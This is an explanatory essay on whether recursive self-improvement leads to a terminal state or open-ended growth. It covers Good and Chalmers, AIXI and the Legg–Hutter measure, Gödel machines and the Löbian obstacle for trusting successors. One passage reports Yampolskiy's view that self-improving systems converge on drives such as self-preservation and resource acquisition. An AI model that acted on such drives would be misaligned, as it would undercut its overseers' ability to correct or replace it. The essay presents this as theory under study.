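# Does a Self-Improving Intelligence Reach a Final State or Keep Growing?

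## The two pictures and the argument between them

Recursive self-improvement is improvement that also makes a system better at making the next improvement. The idea applies to self-modifying systems, which can change their own program, trained parameters or surrounding tools, or build their own successors. Writers disagree about where this process leads. In one picture, it has no natural last step, and the system keeps improving until physical limits or someone's decision stops it. In the other, the system settles into a terminal state, with nothing left to improve or learn.

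For a long time the disagreement concerned hypothetical machines. When Roman Yampolskiy surveyed the field in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), he knew of no working example of recursively self-improving software. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists partial cases, including an AI system that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices and systems that help write the code for new AI systems.

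### Good's argument and Chalmers's induction

The argument for endless improvement goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. His better-known 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first one "the last invention that man need ever make" and thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

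Good's text moves quickly from one better machine to a series of them. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied the reasoning for this step. A machine more intelligent than people is better than people at designing machines, so it can design something more intelligent than anything people can design. Since people designed the machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor.

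Chalmers then cast this as a proof by induction, in which a property passes from each member of a series to the next. Let AI₁ be the first machine more intelligent than any human, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. Chalmers counts one system as significantly more intelligent than another only when the gap is at least δ. His key premise is that whenever AIₙ exists it will create an AIₙ₊₁ significantly more intelligent than itself, "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps an intelligent system from using its capacity to create others: a war, a shortage of energy, a lack of interest, a ban. Since every step adds at least δ, enough steps lead to superintelligence, which Chalmers places at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human stands above a mouse. (Steps of equal size might still be small ones, so he also offers a version in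 which δ is a ratio. If each system is 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator, the series passes a hundredfold increase after 49 generations.)

All of this depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He lists several ways it could be false. Intelligence may have an upper limit. Greater intelligence may not bring greater skill at design. The AI researcher Toby Walsh has pressed this objection, arguing that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability at it. Or returns may diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain in one generation yields only 5 per cent in the next and 2.5 per cent in the one after. If the gains keep halving, the total improvement stays below 22 per cent, however many generations there are.

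Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, raised this last possibility as an outright refutation, since ever-smaller increases reach a limit. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that his definitions exclude such a series, because each step has to be at least δ. That is correct but doesn't settle much, because a definition can fix what counts as a next step without guaranteeing that there is one. Chalmers more or less grants this. He thinks the success of his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis and on the structure of "intelligence space", the range of possible minds and the paths between them. He was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on either.

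Chalmers's positive evidence for the thesis is thin. He notes that small differences in ability among people seem to produce large differences in what they design. Alan Turing gave the world the computer, for example, while an average person designs nothing important. But Turing worked at the very start of his field, so his case is weak evidence about designers who arrive after the large discoveries have been made. Chalmers also reports a parody of Good's argument, suggested by a teacher in one of his audiences. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a "superteacher" could teach still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. It is far from clear that a teacher who is 10 per cent better produces pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the capacity of the brain may bring diminishing returns in any case. A defender of Good can reply that AI designers may change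 the machine itself, while teachers have to work with the brains their pupils already have. Still, the parody shows that the form of the argument doesn't guarantee an explosion, which depends on the facts about the particular skill.

### The argument that there is no stopping point

Chalmers's argument works if the proportionality thesis holds for a hundred or so sufficiently large steps, and he allows that one might doubt it "all the way to infinity". His conclusion that superintelligence will come if nothing prevents it is therefore compatible with a final state far above the human level. The claim that improvement has no natural end is stronger, and the argument for it runs as follows.

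1. Every system in the series can build a better one.
2. Every system that can build a better one does so, unless something prevents it.
3. However good a system is, a better one exists.
4. So the series has no natural last member, and only physical limits or a chosen halt (a decision to stop, by the system itself or by the people who control it) can end it.

The argument above doesn't require improvement to speed up. *Against the singularity hypothesis* divides the better-known claim into three components: a quantity, accelerated growth in that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. The argument here needs only the quantity and some kind of growth, even growth that slows at every step.

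Yampolskiy sketches a proof that premise 1 is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem X. If the program rewrites itself and then solves X, the rewriting was part of solving X, so the program could solve X all along, which contradicts the assumption. The sketch proves less than it seems to, because it confuses two senses of "can": what a program is able to do now, and what it will be able to do after a long series of changes. A child who cannot read this year can learn to read next year without any contradiction. A system may also draw on outside signals, meaning information it does not generate itself, such as new data, test results or a proof checker's verdict, in which case what it becomes depends on more than its original program.

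Chalmers expects trouble with premise 2. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. Machines may be disinclined to create successors, either because their designers made them so or because they are intelligent enough to see that a successor would not serve their interests. One machine that greatly values building better machines might be enough to keep the series going if it comes first, but other machines may be able to block it if it comes later.

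Premise 3 deserves its own line because Good takes it for granted. It looks redundant, since a system can build a better one only if a better one is possible. But suppose human engineers could build the best possible machine. It might design faster and more reliably than any of them, yet there would be no better machine for it to design.

Physical limits are also a problem for premise 3. If the universe permits only so much computation, then beyond some level no better system can exist in it, and the premise is false of the actual world. Defenders of the premise have to read it as a claim about possible programs and treat physics as an external obstacle. Chalmers accepts that physical limits exist and argues only that human intelligence is unlikely to be anywhere near them.

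### The case for a terminal state

Checkers is a small-scale example of a terminal state. Researchers have solved the game, meaning they have found the best play after accounting for every possibility. Yampolskiy observes that once a problem has been solved in this way, performance on it cannot improve further.

His "RSI Convergence Theory" extends this idea to intelligence as a whole. If intelligence has an upper limit, self-improving systems with different origins will reach it by different routes. Once they can't become more capable, they will try to become faster by shrinking their code, until each finds the smallest program with that level of ability. If there is only one such program, they will all have become the same program. Yampolskiy expects it to resemble AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematically defined ideal agent, although it would have to be computable, which AIXI is not.

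Yampolskiy presents this as a thought experiment and gives no proof. He also says it would fail if intelligence is unbounded, if several equally short programs reach the maximum, or if the systems are specialists in different environments. The step about code is doubtful too, because the shortest program for a job is often slow.

He reports an argument from the nature of problems against an upper limit. If intelligence is the ability to find patterns, there is always a pattern with more variables to find, and pure mathematics supplies harder problems without end. This supports premise 3 less than it might appear to, because endless harder problems don't guarantee ever better problem-solvers. One unchanging program may be able to work through all the solvable problems, given enough time and memory.

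### Four things that can become final

A "final state" may refer to the system's program, capability, knowledge or goals, and any of these can stop changing while another continues to change.

A program that prints prime numbers never alters a line of its own code, yet its list of primes grows for as long as it runs. Some computer viruses do the reverse. They rewrite their code to escape detection and go on doing exactly what they did before, so the program keeps changing while the capability stays put. Capability can also rise under an unchanging program, if somebody adds memory or a faster processor. (Yampolskiy does not count this as recursive self-improvement, because the system gets no better at improving itself. It would have to engineer a new kind of memory, and not merely buy more of the old.)

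Either knowledge or capability can be complete while the other keeps growing. Ord points out that even an optimal reasoner would not be omniscient. It would have to perform experiments to gain knowledge, and it might still fail to predict chaotic processes. Its knowledge would keep growing even though its capability was final. A beginner who has learned the rules of chess, by contrast, knows every law of the game but has years of improvement ahead. Much therefore depends on whether complete knowledge means knowing all truths, all laws, or everything relevant to some goal.

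Goals are the part that designers most often want to hold constant. Yampolskiy describes a self-improving system as one that tries to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. He compares the code that may have to stay unchanged, such as the encoded goals, to the DNA that related species share. The rest of the code may be replaced many times. A system's goal can also change while its knowledge stays the same, as when an operator instructs a chess engine to lose.

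Proving that a program will stop rewriting itself does not prove that it will stop learning, and a fixed goal does not limit how skilled the program can become.

### Four ways for improvement to end

A fundamental limit is one that no system of any design could pass. Yampolskiy's examples include the physical limits on computation and the problems that no algorithm can solve. A chosen halt is a decision not to build better systems. A stall is an end that nobody chose and that comes before any fundamental limit. Energy, money or training data may run out, or the design may allow no further improvement. A fixed point is a state that the system's own improvement step leaves unchanged, just as sorting an already sorted list changes nothing.

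A fixed point can coincide with a fundamental limit or with a stall. A perfect checkers player has reached both a fixed point and a fundamental limit. A system is at a fixed point and has also stalled if its search finds no improvements even though better designs exist. The two cases may look the same from inside the process.

A ceiling, meaning a level that capability can approach but not exceed, need not be a fundamental limit. Ord lists separate ceilings for intelligence itself, intelligence per unit of resource, silicon chips, neural networks and training data. He adds that growth may stop below all of them because of limitations in the AI that began it. He complains that people discussing intelligence explosions sometimes tacitly assume that growth would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then model the resulting AI as omniscient or perfectly rational.

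Chalmers takes stalls less seriously. He considers a local maximum, a design that any small change would make worse even though better designs exist further away. He argues that intelligence space has so many dimensions that some path upward probably remains, and that designers can also leap to a distant region where they see something promising. But they must know enough to see it, so the leap depends on their knowledge and not only on the number of paths.

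### Why "never stops" does not mean "grows without bound"

If a better system always exists and each system builds one, improvement never ends. This growth is open-ended, but it may not be unbounded. Unbounded growth eventually passes every finite level. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) quotes Walsh, who drew this distinction by noting that an AI system might improve itself infinitely many times while the total change in its intelligence stays bounded.

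If a system gains 1/2 of a unit of capability in its first round of improvement, 1/4 in its second, 1/8 in its third, and so on, each round covers half the remaining distance to 1. After ten rounds the total is about 0.999. The system can keep improving forever without its total ever reaching 1.

Yampolskiy answered Walsh with the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. Here too the gains shrink towards zero, yet the total eventually passes any level. The terms after 1/2 can be split into groups of two, four, eight and so on without end, and each group adds more than 1/2. But each group is twice as long as the one before, so the growth becomes very slow. The total passes 5 after 83 steps, 10 after 12,367 and 20 after about 272 million. In practice, a bounded process with a ceiling a thousand times above human ability would matter much more than unbounded growth at that pace.

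Whether growth counts as bounded can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Ord compares a system's reliability with the average time between its failures. If a system succeeds at 50 per cent of its tasks, then 75, then 87.5, its reliability has a ceiling of 100 per cent, but its average number of tasks per failure goes from 2 to 4 to 8 and has no ceiling. Chalmers similarly concedes that if his induction succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, so the argument is interesting only for measures that fit the intuitive notion of intelligence.

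The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that the middle ground matters. In a remark quoted on the Alignment Forum, he says that recursive self-improvement "should either flatline or blow up", because only an exact law of diminishing returns would produce anything in between. The economist Robin Hanson expects a slow accumulation of improvements instead. They disagree about pace, but growth can be open-ended at almost any pace, from slow harmonic growth to singular growth, which in the mathematical model reaches infinity at a finite date.

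### A compiler that optimises itself

Gains can also stop altogether. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into code that a machine can run, and an optimising compiler makes the result faster as well. Since a compiler is itself a program, a programmer can feed it its own code. In an illustration that Yampolskiy takes over from an earlier source, the first pass makes the compiler perhaps 20 per cent more efficient and the second a further 3 per cent. After a few more passes the gain is zero, and the compiler has reached a fixed point. (The figures are there to show the pattern. They are not measurements.)

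This is because the passes make the compiler faster without giving it any new optimizations to apply. It gets no better at improving compilers, so the process is not recursive self-improvement in the full sense, even though it takes its own output as input.

Better compilers still exist, and a programmer can start the gains again by adding a new optimisation. The fixed point is only where this compiler's own procedure leads, which may be well short of how good a compiler can be. The case for improvement without a stopping point must therefore assume both that a better system always exists and that the system doing the improving can reach it.

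## Is there a best possible mind? Proofs about ideal agents

Whether a better system always exists depends on what "better" means, and the ordinary notion of intelligence is too vague to settle this. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition exact enough for proofs. Hutter's ideal agent AIXI attains the highest possible score under this definition, but no computer program can. The result therefore partly supports both the view that self-improvement reaches a final state and the view that it continues indefinitely.

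### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter start by informally defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent, written π, is any rule that chooses the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, written μ, is a rule that responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number for how well the agent is doing. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this form. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time.

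The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. The cap of 1 keeps this total finite, and because each environment then has a limited amount of reward to give out, its own rules determine how much speed matters. Without a cap, which agent is better can depend on how much early rewards count against late ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900.

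K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a chosen universal computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A trillion random coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list of results.

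The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, and each extra bit of complexity halves it. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about a millionth. Legg and Hutter base this on Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is preferable. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

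The measure favors agents that do well in many environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score, because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

### Why AIXI comes out on top

AIXI starts with the same environments and weights as the Legg–Hutter score. After each observation, it shifts weight towards the environments that predicted the observation well. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward across all the environments. The Legg–Hutter score is this expected reward calculated at the start, so no agent can score higher than AIXI.

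AIXI therefore maximises the measure by construction. Legg and Hutter say this is no coincidence, since the measure derives from an earlier ranking that Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations. The proof shows that "best on average", with these weights, has a maximum, but it is not independent evidence that AIXI is what people mean by a perfect mind.

AIXI earns the highest reward on average, but not in every environment. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, points this out. Legg and Hutter's own example is a game with twenty $10 notes. A questioner points to each note in turn and hands it over if the player answers yes. Any intelligent player will be answering yes by the thirteenth note, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern may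 survive.

The ceiling on any agent's score is below 1 because, as Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, the environments include a "hell" where the reward is zero whatever the agent does.

AIXI's program and capability are final, but its knowledge is not, because it is a learning rule that starts with no observations of its world. Genewein and colleagues say the fair comparison is between AIXI and a present-day model's architecture and training procedure, not the trained model.

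### Why real systems can only approach the ceiling

AIXI is not computable because K is not. Finding the shortest program that does a job requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those run forever and no general method can identify them all. Even if K were available, working through every possible future would be infeasible.

Computable agents can still get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. Leike and Hutter prove this with a lookup table, using a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less. The agent copies AIXI's choices for the first k steps and can do anything after that. If each step counts 95 per cent as much as the one before, the steps after step 100 carry about 0.6 per cent of the total weight, so a table covering 100 steps brings the agent within 0.006 of AIXI's score. Even if only two signals could reach the agent at each step, the table would need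 about 10^30 entries. The proof also doesn't show how to fill them in, since that would require knowing what AIXI does.

By Leike and Hutter's argument, AIXI's score is a fixed ceiling that no computable agent reaches, but for any computable agent, another comes closer. So on this measure there is always a better program, though the argument doesn't show that the existing program could find it.

The claim that there is always a better program depends on the agent having no fixed lifetime. If only the first m steps count, a finite table can match AIXI exactly, so a best program exists.

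*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines what it can mean to approach AIXI. Some functions that no program can compute outright are still "limit computable," meaning that a program can keep revising its answers so that they converge on the correct one. Exact AIXI is not even limit computable. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same expected reward, and it is hard to determine that they are tied, even though either action would do. An agent that only has to come within a small margin of the best expected reward avoids this problem, and Leike and Hutter show that such an agent is limit computable under a modified definition of expected reward. But nobody can tell in general how long the program has to run before its answer is close enough, so such a system could be close to the best possible performance without any way to confirm it.

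Genewein and colleagues add that some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computation. The brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to keep raising their score by the same amount.

### A toy case

Suppose the world contains an endless list of tasks. The first has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. An agent that has mastered the first k tasks scores 1 − 2^(−k). As in the halving series, the score keeps rising toward 1 without reaching it as the agent masters more tasks, and there is no limit to how many it can master.

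Checkers can be solved because its list of positions ends.

However, an agent can still get a perfect score on an endless list of tasks. If task k is to add two numbers of k digits, an agent that learns the general rule for addition masters every task and scores exactly 1. The toy agent never reaches 1 only because each of its tasks requires something new. Similarly, no single program can do as well as possible across the whole range of environments in the Legg–Hutter measure, because AIXI is incomputable.

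### Does a ceiling rule out an explosion?

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) considers whether intelligence is bounded. In a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe games, programs can easily learn optimal strategies, and nothing can behave more intelligently than those programs do. Chess also has an optimal strategy, searching every line of play to the end of the game, but the computation is far too large to carry out. (Hutter adds that the universe may contain enough matter for a perfect chess player, though probably not for a perfect Go player.) He expects the real world to resemble chess in that systems can get closer and closer to AIXI's score without reaching it.

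Hutter says that, at face value, such a bound makes an intelligence explosion impossible, but this conclusion depends on the scale, as it did with Ord's two measures of reliability. If a chess program's intelligence I rises steadily from 0 to the optimum of 1, its score on the alternative scale 1/(1 − I) is 10 when I is 0.9 and 1,000 when I is 0.999, and it goes to infinity as the program nears perfect play. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at 0.999 seems only slightly less intelligent than a perfect one. He calls the infinity a mathematical singularity that probably corresponds to no real explosion.

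He gives a reason for caution about the original scale too. Among agents that are all close to AIXI, a tiny advantage in score might decide which of them survives or gains power, much as split seconds decide a race. He admits that the analogy is weak, but he is right that a limit on scores doesn't limit the effects of further improvement.

How much the ceiling matters also depends on how far below it people are. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, but Hutter sees no good argument that this progression ends near humans. He doubts that people are already close to optimal at achieving their goals, but he can't rule it out. If they were, the most advanced machines would differ from them mainly in speed and access to information, and people could follow what the machines did by recording it and playing it back in slow motion.

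Genewein and colleagues place human-level AI and superintelligence on a continuum that ends at AIXI. Human-level AI matches a median person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence outperforms large groups of experts in virtually every domain. Ever more powerful systems can approximate AIXI only from below. The advantage of starting from this limit is that it holds for any design, while extrapolations from current systems may fail if superintelligence is very different from them.

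Genewein and colleagues don't use the score literally. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) notes that the measure is only asymptotically computable, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. Genewein and colleagues also compare the theory of AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately provide a recipe for a modern engine. They see a possible connection with current methods, since training a large model to predict text resembles a limited version of the ideal prediction inside AIXI. But they describe the case for getting from there to superintelligence as neither complete nor conclusive. An endpoint of this kind gives a direction for progress, but it doesn't show when we would get there or guarantee that progress will continue.

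### The choice of reference machine

Everything so far assumes a particular reference machine, which the definition does not specify. The choice makes little difference for Kolmogorov complexity. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs through an interpreter, so switching machines changes description lengths by at most a constant number of bits. But the measure's weights depend exponentially on these lengths, so a 100-bit interpreter can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30.

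Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank. They suggested using a simple one, and expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

Leike and Hutter's results on bad priors are much less reassuring. A prior is the set of weights an agent initially gives to possible environments, and they construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow almost any fixed policy. To make it do nothing, for example, the prior gives about 99 per cent of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once it does anything else. The rest goes to the ordinary mixture of environments. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent can expect at most about 0.0099 from acting, so it does nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing. Experience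 doesn't correct the mistake, because the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture lead to the same predictions for an agent that never acts.

If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, an AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior does the same, and loses to an agent that tosses a coin. Leike and Hutter prove that some versions of AIXI score arbitrarily close to the minimum on an ordinary Legg–Hutter measure. Conversely, any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some reference machine. They conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the dogmatic-prior proof to classes of environments that do not contain the agent's own mixture, by adding a heavily weighted variant of each environment that penalizes departures from the policy.

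AIXI meets a weaker standard, Pareto optimality, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter show that every other agent meets this standard too, so it doesn't make AIXI the best agent. For any policy, there are environments that reward it and punish other policies.

A reasonable choice of machine might exclude the ones in these proofs as unnatural, but it is hard to say what "natural" means. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short interpreters between the chosen machine and a standard one. But in the 0.01 example above, the dogmatic machine needs only about seven extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The interpreter in the other direction is longer, but a simple policy such as doing nothing adds little to its length. The requirement also depends on which machine is chosen as the standard. Markus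 Müller tried to derive natural machines from how easily machines simulate one another, but the attempt failed because the required distribution does not exist.

Another reply is to make the agent explore more, as an agent called BayesExp does. Its performance converges on average to the best achievable from its current situation, whichever machine supplies the prior. But BayesExp has to try actions that it has good reason to consider disastrous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap it can't escape, because poor performance is then the best achievable.

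Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice. As a remedy, they suggest gathering as much data as possible from relevant sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it. The result still depends on a choice, but a choice of data is easier to inspect than an abstract choice of machine.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to using simplicity as the weight at all. It supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. An environment's simplicity is no guide to its importance. Weighting tasks by their value to people could put a different agent at the top of the ranking.

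AIXI also can't represent itself, which makes it an awkward ideal for self-modifying systems. It considers only computable environments, and AIXI is not computable, so none of those environments contains AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that treat themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions along with everything else.

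The extension changes which action counts as best. Suppose two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate or betray. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In classical game theory, the rational choice is to betray. An embedded agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates, and both do better than if they had betrayed. The two frameworks therefore define opposite actions as best, so a claim to have found the best possible mind depends on the framework as well as on the reference machine.

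### Would all self-improving systems become the same program?

These results make it possible to test Yampolskiy's theory that self-improving systems of any origin converge on the same program, the shortest one with maximal intelligence. Hutter reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that competition for resources would push a society of artificial agents towards AIXI, until only computing power limited them. Yampolskiy names three conditions for his version.

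Intelligence has an upper limit on the Legg–Hutter measure, but for agents without a fixed lifetime no program attains it, so there is no shortest program of maximal intelligence. Systems' scores could converge while their programs kept changing indefinitely. Among the programs that fit on a particular computer, there is a highest score that some program attains, because there are finitely many such programs. But the best program for one computer may not be the best for another, so systems with different hardware could still end up different.

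The shortest program would also have to be unique. This is doubtful even for tic-tac-toe, where a perfect player that opens in the top-left corner has a mirror image that opens in the top-right, and there is no obvious reason for one program to be longer than the other. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI itself isn't unique, because its definition leaves open how to choose between tied actions. Which program is shortest also depends on the programming language, so the reference-machine problem returns. And since Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, a system that had found the shortest program would have no general way to confirm it and might keep searching.

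Finally, the systems must be general. Genewein and colleagues note that a specialised algorithm may do better than AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, and that AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only once the range of tasks is broad enough. A system that stays in one kind of environment has little reason to give up a specialised design that works there. Competition of the kind Hutter describes might favour generality, but only if the competitors face a wide variety of problems.

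Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, postulates that goals will converge as well, because of basic economic drives such as acquiring resources and self-preservation. That doesn't follow, because two systems may both gather resources but want them for opposite ends, and AIXI's equations work with any computable reward. Yampolskiy also thinks some of the stable resting points for minds are likely below the human level. If so, a self-improving system could settle at one of them long before it came near the shared program at the top.

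## When does a self-rewriting program stop? Proofs about self-modification

Even if a better program always exists, a self-rewriting system has to find one and recognise it as better. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that may change any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the change will be an improvement.

### How the Gödel machine works

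The machine starts with a problem solver and a proof searcher. The solver deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning method, however poor. The searcher runs alongside it and looks for improvements to the whole program, including the searcher itself.

The searcher works from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. They describe what each hardware instruction does, which events bring rewards or penalties, what the designers know about the environment, the machine's initial code, and the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability. They also define the utility function, which is the quantity the machine has to maximise. Schmidhuber usually chooses the total reward expected from now until the end of the machine's life.

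The searcher finds proofs by testing small programs that generate them. Each program has a probability, which is lower for longer programs. The search runs in phases, and in phase i a program with probability P runs for 2^i × P steps. A program with a probability of 1/8 gets one step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10. Short programs get most of the running time, but every program eventually gets as much as it needs. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording an observation of the machine's own state, so they can't add an invalid step.

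Along with the proof, the searcher produces a candidate rewrite. The machine carries it out only if the proof ends in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u(switch now) > u(keep the current program and go on searching),

where u is the utility function. The rewrite may then replace everything, including the proof searcher and the axioms. It may even replace the utility function, but the new one has to be better by the standard of the old one. The machine can't simply promise itself enormous rewards.

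### What the optimality theorem covers

Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is "globally optimal", provided that the axioms are consistent and the utility function can be written formally. He means that starting the rewrite now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. His short proof is that the option to keep searching already includes every alternative the searcher might find later, so a rewrite that beats this option beats those alternatives too.

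Suppose the machine has 1,000 hours left and earns one unit of reward an hour. It has found a rewrite that would double its earnings but delete the proof searcher. If it waits 100 hours, the searcher will find another rewrite that would triple its original earnings. Switching now would earn 2,000 units, while waiting would earn 100 + 2,700 = 2,800, so the target theorem is false and a machine with true axioms will never prove it. But if the first rewrite left the searcher running, switching now would earn 200 + 2,700 = 2,900, and the target theorem would be true.

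The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. A true target theorem may have no proof, or only one that takes longer to find than the machine has left to run. In the example, the machine would have to prove facts about what its own search will find, which is difficult. Axioms can also be consistent but misdescribe the hardware, and the machine might then prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

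### Where the rewriting stops

The Gödel machine stops rewriting itself when its axioms yield no further target theorem. It has then reached a fixed point relative to those axioms, though much better programs may exist. The machine cannot in general determine that no such proof remains, so its proof searcher may run forever without changing anything.

Schmidhuber accepts this limit. He notes that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves a single target theorem. He also points to Blum's speed-up theorem, which shows that for some tasks, every program can be replaced by a much faster one. Even on these tasks, a Gödel machine may stall because it can't prove that the replacement is faster.

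Schmidhuber's defence is that people cannot do much without a proof either. That seems too strong, since engineers often adopt changes because they did well in tests. He could reply that the axioms include probability theory, so the machine can prove that a rewrite has higher *expected* utility given the test results. This makes the machine less rigid, but what it learns from a test still depends on assumptions about the environment that its designers wrote into the axioms.

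The machine can also end its own rewriting. If the best policy is to press the same lever forever, as fast as possible, the machine may prove that it should delete its proof searcher. With other goals, it may invest in improving itself instead. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with 100 years to live that proves it should spend ten of them building faster hardware.

The program may also put off a useful change forever. If the change would be just as good tomorrow as today, the program can't prove that switching now beats waiting, and tomorrow it will face the same tie. Yampolskiy lists this "procrastination paradox" among the obstacles to self-improvement. Schmidhuber offers a version of the target theorem that only requires switching to be at least as good as waiting. This breaks the tie but also permits rewrites that gain nothing, so the program could keep changing without improving.

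### Löb's theorem and trust in successors

Schmidhuber argues that one target theorem also covers all later rewrites, because it compares the machine's whole future with and without the change. Such a theorem is difficult to prove when the successor will act on its own proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that an agent "tiles" when it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn.

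Suppose a parent and its successor both reason from the same axioms, T, and each acts only after proving that the action is safe. The parent can't check all the successor's actions in advance, because the successor is meant to think of things the parent hasn't. The parent therefore needs a general guarantee that whenever T proves an action safe, the action is safe.

Löb's theorem rules this out. For any statement φ, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ. So T can prove the guarantee only for statements it can prove anyway. If it proved the guarantee for every statement, it would prove every statement, including that 0 = 1 and that disastrous actions are safe.

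The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T proves L, then φ." Assume that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".

1. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that T can describe. Putting this together with L gives a proof of φ.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
3. With the assumption, this gives "if T proves L, then φ".
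4. But that sentence is L. So T proves L, and by step 1 it proves φ.

The theorem rules out only one kind of proof about the successor. It doesn't show that the successor is unsafe or that no better one exists. But a parent program that requires that kind of proof will stall, even if the successor is an exact copy of it running on a faster computer.

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give the successor weaker axioms than its parent. A parent that has T plus the assumption "whatever T proves is true" can trust a successor that has only T. That successor can trust only something weaker still. A parent with ten such assumptions, stacked, can approve ten generations, each with a weaker logic than the one before.

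*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) describes proof-based agents that can approve successors similar to themselves. To do so, the agents must be able to prove certain convenient properties of their environment. Soares shows that causal graphs (diagrams of which events influence which) have these properties when they have a particular structure. In other environments, there is no guarantee that the agents can approve such successors.

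Another approach replaces certainty with probability, so that a system can hold beliefs about its own beliefs that are only approximately right. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) regard this as a partial solution. Their own design requires only approximate trust over a limited number of simulated steps, so it misses a fault that appears one step later.

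One could also leave part of the system fixed. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for researchers to work on tiling, suggests a learning algorithm with a "fixed meta level" that is still general enough to produce a very powerful AI. It might be easier to show that such an AI will have desirable properties, but the fixed part can never improve.

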